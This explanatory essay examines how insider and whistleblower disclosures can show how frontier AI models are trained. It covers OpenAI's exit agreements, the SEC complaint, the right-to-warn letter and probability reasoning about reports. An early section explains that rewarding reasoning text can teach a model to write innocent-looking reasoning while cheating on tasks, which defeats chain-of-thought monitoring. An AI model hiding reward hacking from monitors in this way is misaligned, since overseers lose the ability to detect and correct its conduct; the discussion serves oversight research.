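# Insider and whistleblower disclosure as evidence about how frontier AI models are trained

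## What insiders know about training, and how their word counts as evidence

Frontier AI models, such as those in OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini series, are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few companies build them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most of what outsiders know about these companies' practices is what the companies deliberately disclose, whether by choice, by industry custom or because a rule requires it.

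Insiders, the other source of evidence, are current or former employees, contractors or board members with non-public knowledge of a developer's work. A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. A leak is an unauthorised disclosure of non-public information, usually to a journalist and usually unattributed. How much an insider can establish about training depends on which part of it they could see and how their claim reached the public.

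### How developers train a model

A frontier model is a neural network, which amounts to a very large set of numbers (the weights) that together turn an input into an output. Training adjusts those numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes development as beginning with data. Staff and contractors collect raw material, much of it from the web, remove duplicates and filter out harmful content. The developer then pre-trains the model by running billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm corrects the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

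Post-training covers the stages after the first large training run. Engineers may train the model further on chosen examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring rule rates the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score, or reward, may reflect human preferences or a mechanical check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Each attempt is called an episode, and one model may go through millions.

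Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can supervise this text as well as the answer. Procedures for supervising a model's training or behaviour, such as reading the chain of thought or having people review outputs, are called oversight methods.

### What developers claim about it

Some claims concern data. Anthropic states in its *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 that its web crawler does not access password-protected pages. Other claims concern what the developer rewarded. In the same document, Anthropic writes that post-training aimed at the values in Claude's "constitution", a published statement of how the model should behave. Claims can also concern how much computing power safety teams received when a developer had promised them a share.

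Narrow claims about oversight methods can matter a great deal. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the system card of Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued not to train on the model's chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why this matters. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training puts little pressure on the reasoning text to look good, and models that cheat on a task often write openly that they are about to. If the reward also depends on the reasoning, training may teach the model to write innocent reasoning and cheat anyway. A model's monitorability, or how well people or software can detect what it is doing, therefore depends partly on how it was trained. Chain-of-thought monitoring was later part of a dispute at OpenAI.

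### Why outsiders cannot read the answer off the model

A model's finished weights contain no record of how it was trained, and it is hard for outsiders to establish even whether a particular book was in the training data. Researchers have tried membership inference, which uses statistical tests to look for signs that a model was trained on a given text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that these tests are unsound as proof. A positive result is convincing only if the false positive rate is low, and estimating that rate requires knowing how often the test would be positive for a model that was not trained on the text. Outsiders have no such model for comparison, and retraining a frontier model without one book is impractical. The researchers make exceptions for cases where the text's owner adds special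 marker strings or a watermark before a developer collects it, or can get the model to reproduce the text itself.

Questions about rewards are harder still. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that keep verifiable records of what AI chips compute. Such records could in principle show that a developer trained a model to follow a given constitution, but the paper describes doing this in practice, particularly while preserving privacy, as an open problem. The cryptographic protocol in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets a developer substantiate a claim about a model without revealing its weights or data. The paper cautions that the resulting certificate covers one stated objective, on test sequences that the auditor picks, and is not a broader guarantee of safety or provenance.

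Published documents contain little detail about how frontier models are trained. The Opus 5 system card is more than 190 pages long, but its general account of training data and process is only a few short paragraphs. EU law also requires a public summary of training content. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model, Anthropic ticked the box for the largest amount of text, "more than 10 trillion" tokens (fragments of words). Asked to list the most relevant domain names crawled, the company described types of site and named ".com, .org, and .net". AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* project page reports 80 such summaries, with problems including vagueness and incompleteness, and none for 46 other models.

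Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, though part of the drop may come from revised criteria and the addition of new companies. Training data and training compute were among the topics developers disclosed least about.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) conclude that public information cannot support real assurance, because it rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test or whether a company softened a bad result. They call for independent auditors with access to training processes, compute allocation, governance records and staff. Developers now grant such access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Until it becomes routine, outsiders will depend a good deal on what individual insiders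 choose to disclose.

### Who sees which facts

The relevant facts are spread across different groups within a company. An engineer on a training run can usually open the configuration, the reward code and the logs, and so knows what the software did on that run, but not necessarily on the next. Safety staff know which tests they ran and what they advised, but may learn only second hand whether the training team took the advice. Executives decide how to divide the computing power but seldom read reward code. Data contractors compare answers, rate their safety and try to provoke bad behaviour from models. They know their own instructions but often know little about how the developer used the results.

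Companies deepen these divisions for security reasons. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI let employees see only the projects they were cleared for, a practice called "information tenting". While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, code-named Strawberry, the team could discuss the project only with colleagues who had access to it. The aim was to stop rivals from copying OpenAI's models, but the restrictions also mean that fewer people can notice a problem or contradict a false report of one.

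The scale of training also limits what insiders know. For Opus 5, Anthropic had an older model summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of training, and staff reviewed the summaries along with underlying transcripts. Various Claude models read roughly 400 transcripts in full, and a human examined their noteworthy claims. An employee who truthfully says that the company reviewed training may have read very few of the transcripts.

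A developer can also be wrong about its own training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic disclosed such a case in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error had exposed about 8% of the model's chains of thought to the reward function. The error had gone unnoticed for a long time and had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood estimates that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught it. If 8% of episodes have the fault, a random sample of 100 would miss it only about once in 4,000 tries. Redwood suggests that the error arose because many groups built training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for the whole, but it says this is speculation. Before the discovery, an Anthropic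 employee could have stated in good faith, but wrongly, that the company had kept Opus 4.6's chain of thought away from the reward function.

An insider may help an investigator more by identifying a record than by offering a conclusion. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists training facts that a developer could record and tie to a particular model: dataset versions, training scripts, settings such as the learning rate, chip types, start and end times, and checksums of the logs. An investigator who knows that a log exists can ask for it. The list does not include decisions to skip a review or the share of chips that a safety team received, so investigators have to rely more on internal messages and staff members' memories for those facts.

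### The forms a disclosure takes

The same claim about training can become public in several ways, which differ in what others can check and in the consequences of lying.

| Form | What others can check | What a false statement costs the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Internal report | The company can compare it with its own logs. Outsiders usually never hear of it. | Standing with colleagues, perhaps the job |
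| Report to a regulator | Officials can ask for records and question staff, as far as their powers reach. | For a knowing lie to a US federal agency on a material point, up to five years in prison |
| Sworn testimony | Opposing lawyers can cross-examine the witness and seek documents. | Prosecution for perjury, with up to five years in prison under US federal law |
| Named public statement | Anyone can look up the speaker's job and dates, and the company can answer. | Reputation, future employment, possibly a lawsuit |
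| Unattributed leak | The journalist may know the source and see documents. Readers rely on the journalist. | The journalist's trust, and little else unless the name comes out |
| Anonymous post | Only the details in the post itself | Almost nothing, unless someone identifies the author |

A penalty for lying makes a statement more credible only if the speaker believes the lie could be discovered. Sworn testimony about an unrecorded private conversation is therefore weaker evidence than the table suggests, and an anonymous post with an authentic document attached may be stronger. Honest speakers also risk retaliation, which is any harm an employer imposes on someone for reporting, such as dismissal, a lawsuit or loss of equity. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids retaliation, and the California experts considered whether to extend that protection to contractors a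 central question.

Secrecy also limits the details insiders can safely give. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, the former OpenAI researcher William Saunders separates trade secrets, which would help a rival copy a system, from the much larger body of confidential information, which includes internal discussions and safety systems that give no competitive edge. An insider who says that managers overrode a safety review can give the date and say who was present without revealing any technology. But an insider describing how a reward was designed may have to be vague about the details others would need to test the claim. Saunders suggests an independent organisation that would receive such concerns in confidence and could then say publicly that several people had raised them.

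### Observation, hearsay and opinion

Courts distinguish what a witness perceived from what somebody told the witness, a distinction that is equally useful outside court. "I read the reward code, and it took the chain of thought as an input" is direct observation. "A colleague on the run told me that it did" is hearsay. The speaker may be honest but the colleague confused, and the listener cannot question the colleague. An investigator can still use hearsay to work out whom to ask. "The company has become careless about oversight" is an opinion, and logs alone cannot confirm or refute it until the speaker says which acts it is based on.

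A warning about risk differs from a claim of fact. Saunders defines a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it in future. Readers can test an argument by examining its steps, and an insider has special authority only on the non-public facts among its premises. A researcher may be right that the company skipped a check but wrong that the check mattered, or the reverse. Disclosures often mix factual claims with warnings, so it makes sense to separate them before judging how probable each is.

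### Putting a number on a report

For a claim of fact, the likelihood ratio expresses how strongly a report supports it. The ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. It multiplies the odds that held before the evidence came in:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the report if true ÷ chance of the report if false)

In a hypothetical example, a developer claims to have applied an oversight method. Before anyone speaks, there is a 20% chance that it skipped the method, or odds of 20 to 80, which is 0.25. The chance that an insider reports the method was skipped is 30% if it was and 3% if it wasn't, since a report can be false through malice or, perhaps more often, honest error. A report is therefore 30 ÷ 3 = 10 times as likely if the developer skipped the method. After a report, the odds that it did so rise to 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, which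 is a probability of 2.5 ÷ 3.5, or about 71%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 1,000 such developers, 200 skip the method, and 60 of those draw a report. The other 800 apply it, but 24 of them draw a false report. So 60 of the 84 reports are true.

The result depends heavily on the rate of false reports, which nobody can measure well. If that rate is 10% instead of 3%, as might suit an anonymous post that carries no risk for its author, the ratio drops to 3 and the final probability to 43%. If fear of retaliation deters true and false reports in equal proportion, the ratio stays at 10 but reports become rarer. Silence is then less reassuring, especially where a company has paid for it.

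Suppose a second person comes forward. If this person worked on another part of the run and noticed the omission independently, with the same chances of 30% and 3%, the two ratios multiply to 100 and the chance that the claim is true rises to about 96%. This is corroboration, meaning support from a source that does not depend on the person who made the claim. If the second person only repeats what the first one said, the repetition is about equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so its ratio is close to 1 and the chance stays near 71%. If the second person uses some judgement, passing on a true story half the time and a false one 40% of the time, the chance rises only to about 76%. A news story that cites three people familiar with the matter could rest on three independent observers, or on one observer and two people repeating that observer's account.

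Denials need the same treatment. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees may be dishonest as a group when they share a reward, such as a model's release or a rise in the company's market value. Denials from ten colleagues with the same stake are therefore closer to one independent piece of evidence than to ten. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss a related problem in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which considers using whistleblowers and staff interviews to police treaties. Both methods are relatively simple and have precedents, but they are less useful when a violation needs few accomplices, or when the accomplices are loyal or lie well. Hiding a second data centre would probably take a large workforce, whereas two engineers might be enough to change a reward function.

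## OpenAI's exit agreements and the silence they bought

Before May 2024, few former OpenAI employees criticised the company in public, and outsiders could not tell whether they had little to complain about or felt unable to speak. Kelsey Piper's Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024), published on 17 May, gave part of the answer. It reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused stood to lose vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned as part of their pay.

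The exit papers combined a promise not to criticize OpenAI, even on the basis of public facts (nondisparagement), with a promise not to disclose its non-public information (confidentiality). OpenAI soon released most former staff from the ban on criticism, but they still had to keep its secrets.

### What departing staff had to sign

OpenAI was then a private company worth about $80 billion, and its employees often received most of their expected pay as equity. Technology workers normally regard vested equity as their own property, but Vox published an OpenAI separation letter that required anyone with vested units to sign a release of claims within 60 days in order to keep them.

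A release of claims is ordinarily just a waiver of the right to sue, so an employee who had read the equity terms on joining might have expected nothing more. The document OpenAI gave departing employees also contained the nondisparagement and confidentiality terms and limits on recruiting the company's staff. Employees who signed kept equity they had already earned.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces some of the clauses. The ban on criticism had no end date. Signers also agreed to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever", so they could not explain their silence. Anyone who broke these promises was liable, without limit, for all damages OpenAI might incur. In the post's original interpretation, another clause, on interfering with OpenAI's business relationships, banned almost anything that might hurt the company. Jacob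 Hilton, a former employee who had been subject to one of the agreements, thought it only prohibited taking those relationships away from OpenAI.

In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI gave departing employees seven days to sign the exit papers before they expired. One employee asked for another week to review them, and a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was warned that not signing "could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

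Most people signed. When one former employee refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI dropped the threat to cancel his units from its later documents and instead warned that it would exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional events at which staff of a private company can sell their equity. Because the units were not traded on a stock market, exclusion could leave him with units worth millions on paper and no way to sell them.

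Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left after losing trust in OpenAI's leadership, also refused to sign, which put all his vested equity at risk. OpenAI later said that it had cancelled nobody's vested equity, whether or not they had signed, but Kokotajlo had to decide before the company gave that assurance. In June 2024, in remarks that Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes from The New York Times, he accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build human-level AI first. His willingness to risk his equity makes it less likely that he was insincere, but it doesn't show how much of the criticised conduct he had seen firsthand.

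### From the first report to the release

On 18 May, the day after Piper's article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling equity. He said the company had never used it and that he had not known about it. In a message to staff that was also leaked to Vox, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month earlier.

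Vox published its second report on 22 May, using hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president in charge of personnel, had signed the separation letter with the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the nondisparagement agreement. Altman's signature appeared three times on the incorporation papers of the holding company for OpenAI's equity, dated 10 April 2023. Those papers let the company cancel the vested units of anyone who did not sign a release within 60 days, reduce to zero the units of anyone it dismissed, and choose who could take part in tender offers. Vox asked how such clauses could have got there without Altman's knowledge. Kwon apologised for the distress the company had caused but did not answer directly.

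The signatures are strong evidence of OpenAI's terms but weaker evidence of what Altman knew. Chief executives sometimes sign long documents that lawyers have drafted without reading them, so Altman's denial could be true. It is harder to believe that the company as a whole had overlooked the provision, since its representatives were invoking it in emails to departing staff that spring.

OpenAI's claim that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity may well be accurate, and Vox's second report gave no example of a cancellation. But this doesn't show that the threat had no effect, since OpenAI had no need to carry it out against people who signed. The claim also doesn't address whether OpenAI would have blocked sales of equity. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to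 change.

Staff questioned OpenAI executives at a meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI removed the nondisparagement terms from its standard exit papers and began writing to former employees to release them from those terms. In the message, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI promised that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units". The release did not cover agreements in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

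The reversal took only six days, largely because the claim was easy to prove. Many former employees had received the exit documents, and each copy could corroborate the others. Altman conceded the main point within a day. An insider who says OpenAI skipped a check during a training run has a much harder claim to prove, because the logs that could settle it stay on the company's computers.

### How far the release reached

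It was hard to establish which former employees were free to speak. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people may have signed the agreements, but when the post appeared, only five had publicly reported being released. Its list of former staff included people who now evaluated AI models or advised governments. A few of those listed wrote in to say that they had never signed.

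Some of the silence was due to the secrecy clause. One former employee, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, wanted to announce his release but realised he had promised never to reveal the agreement. He asked the company for permission and got it. He suspected that others might be holding back for the same reason.

Piper commented under the post that she was confident the release was wide. About half a dozen former employees she had interviewed before the change later told her that OpenAI had released them, and she saw nothing they had in common that would have led the company to single them out. Nobody had contacted her to say they were still bound, except people with mutual agreements. OpenAI did not reliably write to those who had signed before 2019, but it released them when they asked. The people with mutual agreements included Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and, she thought, probably the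 former OpenAI staff who led Anthropic. Her account is decent evidence that OpenAI released ordinary employees, but weaker evidence about the most senior people, whose knowledge of decisions about training may matter most.

### The duty of confidentiality

OpenAI wrote to some former employees that it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all. It released others only from the terms on criticism and on recruiting staff. None of the publicly quoted messages permitted former employees to reveal how OpenAI trained its models.

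Beth Barnes, who had signed an agreement and went on to lead research at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, explained in the same discussion that confidentiality agreements already prohibit criticism based on what someone saw inside a company. A nondisparagement agreement therefore adds a restriction only when the criticism rests on public information. Barnes listed confidentiality first among the things that discourage safety-related criticism of AI companies. The others were the companies' informal power, for example to collaborate less or make life harder for a critic's colleagues, and researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts.

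Most of the important facts about training are not public. A former employee whom OpenAI had released from a promise not to criticise the company could call its published safety policy inadequate, but still could not safely publish that a particular reward function had taken the model's chain of thought as an input. Yet the claim about the reward function is the one an investigator could check against code and logs.

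OpenAI described its remaining terms in a survey for *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. It said that its confidentiality clauses could affect some forms of public disclosure, but contained exceptions for reports inside the company and to regulators. It also said that it used only mutual nondisparagement agreements. Under those terms, a regulator may learn facts about training that the public never hears, if an insider knows which regulator to approach and the regulator has reason to act.

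### The complaint to the SEC

In mid-2024 one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws that protect investors. The SEC's Rule 21F-17(a) forbids impeding anyone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement.

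Lawyers for the whistleblowers followed up with a letter to the SEC's chairman on 1 July, and The Washington Post (2024) revealed it on 13 July. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the firm representing them, sets out four alleged violations:

- OpenAI's nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
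- Employees needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep secret the very agreements that contained these violations.
- Employees had to give up the financial rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with such terms, fine the company for each improper contract, and require it to tell current and former staff about their rights.

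OpenAI had already dropped the nondisparagement terms by then, but that would not necessarily have protected it from SEC sanctions. In 2015 the SEC sanctioned the engineering company KBR over a confidentiality statement, even though KBR agreed to correct the wording and contact the employees who had signed it. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan agreed to pay $18 million over agreements that the SEC said had impeded clients from reporting to the agency.

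In August Senator Charles Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman asking for copies of the revised agreements. He also asked how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, whether OpenAI had granted it, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. The answers about permission could have shown how the consent requirement worked in practice. Grassley set a deadline of 15 August.

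The SEC complaint has no known public outcome. WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks*, a second-hand account, reported that the SEC had responded to the complaint but that it was unclear whether an investigation had begun. The Information's article about a later OpenAI whistleblower policy mentioned the request for an investigation and the removal of the exit terms, but no SEC decision. The SEC often does not disclose whether it is investigating, so the lack of a visible penalty is not good evidence that the agreements were lawful.

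The rule is also limited to reports about possible breaches of securities law, such as misleading investors about a safety programme. It would not protect a report about a risky training decision that broke no such law, which is one reason California later restricted contracts that prevent certain reports about AI risk.

### Similar terms at other developers

Anthropic also used secret nondisparagement agreements. The Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) notes that Anthropic publicly renounced such clauses in July 2024. Anthropic said at the time that it had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It had begun removing them on 1 June, about a week after OpenAI's reversal.

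Anthropic said that it had never tied the terms to vested equity. This difference is important because companies usually offer severance agreements to people they dismiss or lay off, and someone who refuses to sign typically loses some extra pay, not years of earnings. The secrecy was much the same, though. Anthropic said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about this. A former employee, whom Anthropic had by then released from their agreement, replied that it had explicitly forbidden any mention of its existence. Anthropic also promised not to enforce older agreements against people who raised safety concerns, but said it would keep honouring mutual ones.

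In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, Anthropic said its agreements contained no nondisparagement or confidentiality clauses that could deter people from disclosing AI safety concerns. Google DeepMind said its clauses limited only public disclosure and left people free to report internally or to regulators. Both companies were describing their own contracts, and the 2024 experience with OpenAI's exit agreements is a reason to want to see the documents.

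The US National Labor Relations Board, which protects workers' right to organise, ruled some of Meta's nondisparagement and confidentiality clauses illegal. Meta still obtained an order enforcing its terms against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook. The British MP Louise Haigh said that Wynn-Williams faced a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Meta says she signed the agreement voluntarily and must keep to it. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute judged that Meta's active enforcement of a nondisparagement agreement undermined an otherwise reasonable whistleblowing policy. The dispute does not concern AI training, but it could deter Meta's AI researchers from speaking out.

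### What silence is worth

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* observed that outsiders could easily mistake the silence of former staff for a lack of serious criticism. The hypothetical developer from the previous section helps show how large that mistake might be. In that example, there was a 20% starting chance that the developer had skipped an oversight method, and an insider reported the omission 30% of the time if it was real and 3% of the time if it was not.

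An insider who is free to speak therefore stays silent 70% of the time if the developer skipped the method and 97% of the time if it did not. As with a report, the likelihood ratio for silence multiplies the starting odds of 0.25:

odds after silence = 0.25 × (0.70 ÷ 0.97) ≈ 0.18

That is a probability of about 15%. So one person's silence is mildly reassuring when that person could have spoken.

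Suppose that an exit agreement makes both true and false reports ten times rarer, so the insider reports a real omission 3% of the time and an imaginary one 0.3% of the time. The insider then stays silent 97% of the time if the developer skipped the method and 99.7% of the time if it didn't, so after silence the chance that the developer skipped it stays just under 20%. The next table adds a milder agreement that halves both rates, and shows what happens if ten equally well-placed people all say nothing.

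| The insiders' situation | Chance of a report if the method was skipped / applied | Chance it was skipped, after one person's silence | After ten people's silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to speak | 30% / 3% | 15% | 1% |
| Agreement halves reports | 15% / 1.5% | 18% | 5% |
| Agreement cuts reports tenfold | 3% / 0.3% | just under 20% | 16% |

Under the strict agreement, the silence of ten people is slightly less reassuring than the silence of one person who is free to speak. The last column is also calculated as if the ten people decide independently. That is optimistic for colleagues who hold the same equity, so the silence of even ten unrestricted people would usually be less reassuring than the 1% figure would imply.

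Nobody has measured how much OpenAI's agreements reduced reporting. Barnes recalled that fear of a financial penalty never affected her decisions, though she thought having signed probably had some effect, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her promises. Hilton thought some people had felt quite constrained, while others might not have noticed the clause when they signed. A tenfold cut may therefore be too high an estimate for the ban on criticism alone. The confidentiality agreement also applies to facts about training, and OpenAI's release left that agreement in force.

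The problem is worse when an agreement is secret, because outsiders do not know which row of the table applies. Someone who assumed that OpenAI's former staff could speak freely would have lowered the estimate to 15% when it should have stayed near 20%. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of a strict agreement would have estimated about 17.5%.

As a partial remedy, the LessWrong post proposed that former OpenAI staff who were free of the agreement say so, which would make the silence of the rest more noticeable. The idea was modelled on the "warrant canary", a statement on a company's website that it has never received a secret government demand for its customers' data. If the company removes the statement, readers can guess that it has received one. The proposal could reveal who was still under a ban on criticism, but it would not free anyone to discuss training.

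Barnes favoured another idea, which she credited to a colleague named Paul. A company would mark certain public statements as especially important, and employees could anonymously attach public caveats or contradictions to them. She suggested using it for promises to pause development, but it could also apply to a claim that the company had not trained on a model's chain of thought. If such a channel raised the chance of a true report in the example to 80% and false reports stayed at 3%, one insider's silence would lower the probability of a skipped method from 20% to about 5%.

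## The right-to-warn letter and what followed

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked developers not to punish insiders who warn about dangers, including in some cases where the warning reveals confidential information. OpenAI had begun releasing former staff from their promises not to criticise it 12 days earlier.

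Seven people signed the letter by name and six anonymously. Eleven of the 13 worked or had worked at OpenAI. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind and had previously been at Anthropic. All four signatories still at OpenAI withheld their names, so Nanda was the only current employee of any developer to sign openly. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

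People could sign the letter without knowing of a hidden hazard. Nanda said he had nothing to warn about at either company. He signed because he thought any company trying to build such powerful AI should protect people who speak up. The letter is therefore poor evidence about how any particular developer trained its models, but it is important for what its signatories requested.

### The gap in whistleblower law

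The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that nobody else does, but have only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with the public. Employees could disclose this information, but broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the company itself. Ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because they "focus on illegal activity", and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

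Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, gave the example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which the company promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities. If managers gave the testing team too little time, the company might break that promise without breaking any law. An employee who noticed might have nobody to tell except the company.

Many decisions about training can also create risks without breaking the law. For example, rewarding a model for innocent-looking reasoning may make it harder to monitor, and may be legal.

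### The four principles

The letter's first principle is that a company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk. Nor will it punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other benefits the employee has already earned. The principle covers opinions and public information, and was clearly aimed at OpenAI's exit agreements.

Under the second principle, the company would set up a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former staff to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation. Saunders, who signed the letter, gives the example of a report that goes simultaneously to every board member, an official at a relevant regulator and a technical expert elsewhere in government, so that no single recipient could suppress it. His example of a bad system is a phone line to one board member, who can identify the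 caller and keep embarrassing concerns quiet.

The third principle would let staff take their concerns to the public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property. Saunders imagines a company whose managers say in meetings that they don't care whether its systems make fair decisions. An employee should be able to repeat this publicly, because it reveals nothing about how the technology works.

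Under the fourth and most contentious principle, the company would promise not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risk "after other processes have failed". The signatories agreed that once an adequate process for raising concerns anonymously exists, staff should use it first, but said that staff should remain free to go to the public until then. They also agreed that staff should always avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

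Saunders illustrates the condition with an employee called Eve, whose company has promised to answer anonymous reports within 30 days. Eve reports a concern, gets no answer by the deadline and then talks to a journalist, revealing as little as she can. Under the condition, this is acceptable, but ignoring a working process and posting a rant containing intellectual property would not be. A company could therefore avoid most public disclosures by building a reporting channel that works.

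### Where a fact about post-training falls

The third principle depends on Saunders's distinction between trade secrets and other confidential information. Facts about post-training can be either, as these hypothetical disclosures show.

| Disclosure | Type of information | Who could hear it under the four principles |
|---|---|---|
| The company's published account of training is too vague to check | Public information and opinion | Anyone |
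| Managers cut a review of the reward function from two weeks to two days | Confidential, but no use to a rival | Anyone |
| The reward function took the chain of thought as an input | Confidential, and arguably a trade secret | Anyone, unless it counts as a trade secret |
| The reward code itself, with the training data and settings | Trade secret | The board, regulators and an independent organisation; the public only if that process is missing or has failed |

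The third row is the difficult one. A company could call the statement a trade secret because it describes how a system works. But a rival would learn very little from it, and it is hard to argue that a one-sentence answer is a valuable secret when a competitor, Anthropic, has published the equivalent fact about some of its own models.

To prove the statement to sceptical readers, an insider might need to show them the reward code, which is probably a trade secret. The third principle would therefore often protect the statement but not the best evidence for it. A regulator or independent organisation could examine the code in confidence and say whether the statement was true, so the second principle is more useful for questions about training than it might first appear.

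### Objections to the letter

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the spirit of the letter was sensible but called its fourth principle "obviously crazy". He argued that disclosing a frontier developer's confidential information could itself be dangerous, even with good intentions, and that the principle would let safety staff disclose whatever they judged necessary. He would have accepted a narrower right to discuss risk without revealing confidential material.

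Achiam also worried that product teams would lose trust in safety staff who might later talk about a launch in public, and would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Outsiders would then learn less too, since people kept out of meetings have less to disclose. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had sought out her ethical concerns before launches, knowing that she could delay the launches. Her experience shows that such trust is possible, but she was raising concerns internally, and colleagues might be warier of someone who could publish them.

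The letter's condition makes the fourth principle narrower than Achiam suggested, but the condition is vague. The signatories did not say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. An employee might take a month's silence as failure while the company thought it was still investigating. Saunders accepted that the principles were not precise enough to be laws and that companies would have to work out the details. An independent organisation could settle some of these disputes if both sides trusted it.

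Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, wrote in *The Open Letter* that he had expected the right-to-warn letter to warn about bias, misinformation or loss of control, but found that it was about regulations and nondisclosure agreements. He argued that if the signatories believed the dangers were so serious, they should start by describing them, whatever the consequences.

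This is a little unfair. Kokotajlo had already put his equity at risk, and Hilton pointed out that people who disclosed confidential information could still be fired and sued. Five signatories also had jobs at the companies concerned. But Hammond was right that the letter contained no specific allegation about any system, and it gave no information about how OpenAI trained its models.

### What the companies adopted

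By 2026 the developers had made the most progress on the letter's first principle. OpenAI and Anthropic had both dropped their standard nondisparagement agreements, although each kept some mutual ones. Meta's legal action against Sarah Wynn-Williams was a conspicuous exception.

Companies made partial progress on the second principle. Askell said in June 2024 that Anthropic already had an anonymous hotline for staff to report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024, before the letter, and published its Raising Concerns Policy that October.

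The Future of Life Institute found in its summer 2025 index that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. In July 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, began a campaign to persuade the others to publish theirs. By the summer of 2026, the institute could also assess Meta's policy.

A company hotline still falls short of the signatories' request that reports reach regulators and an independent organisation as well as the board. It also adds little to public knowledge, since outsiders rarely hear of internal reports. To judge whether a reporting channel works, outsiders would need to know how many reports it receives, what the company does about them, and what happens to the people who make them.

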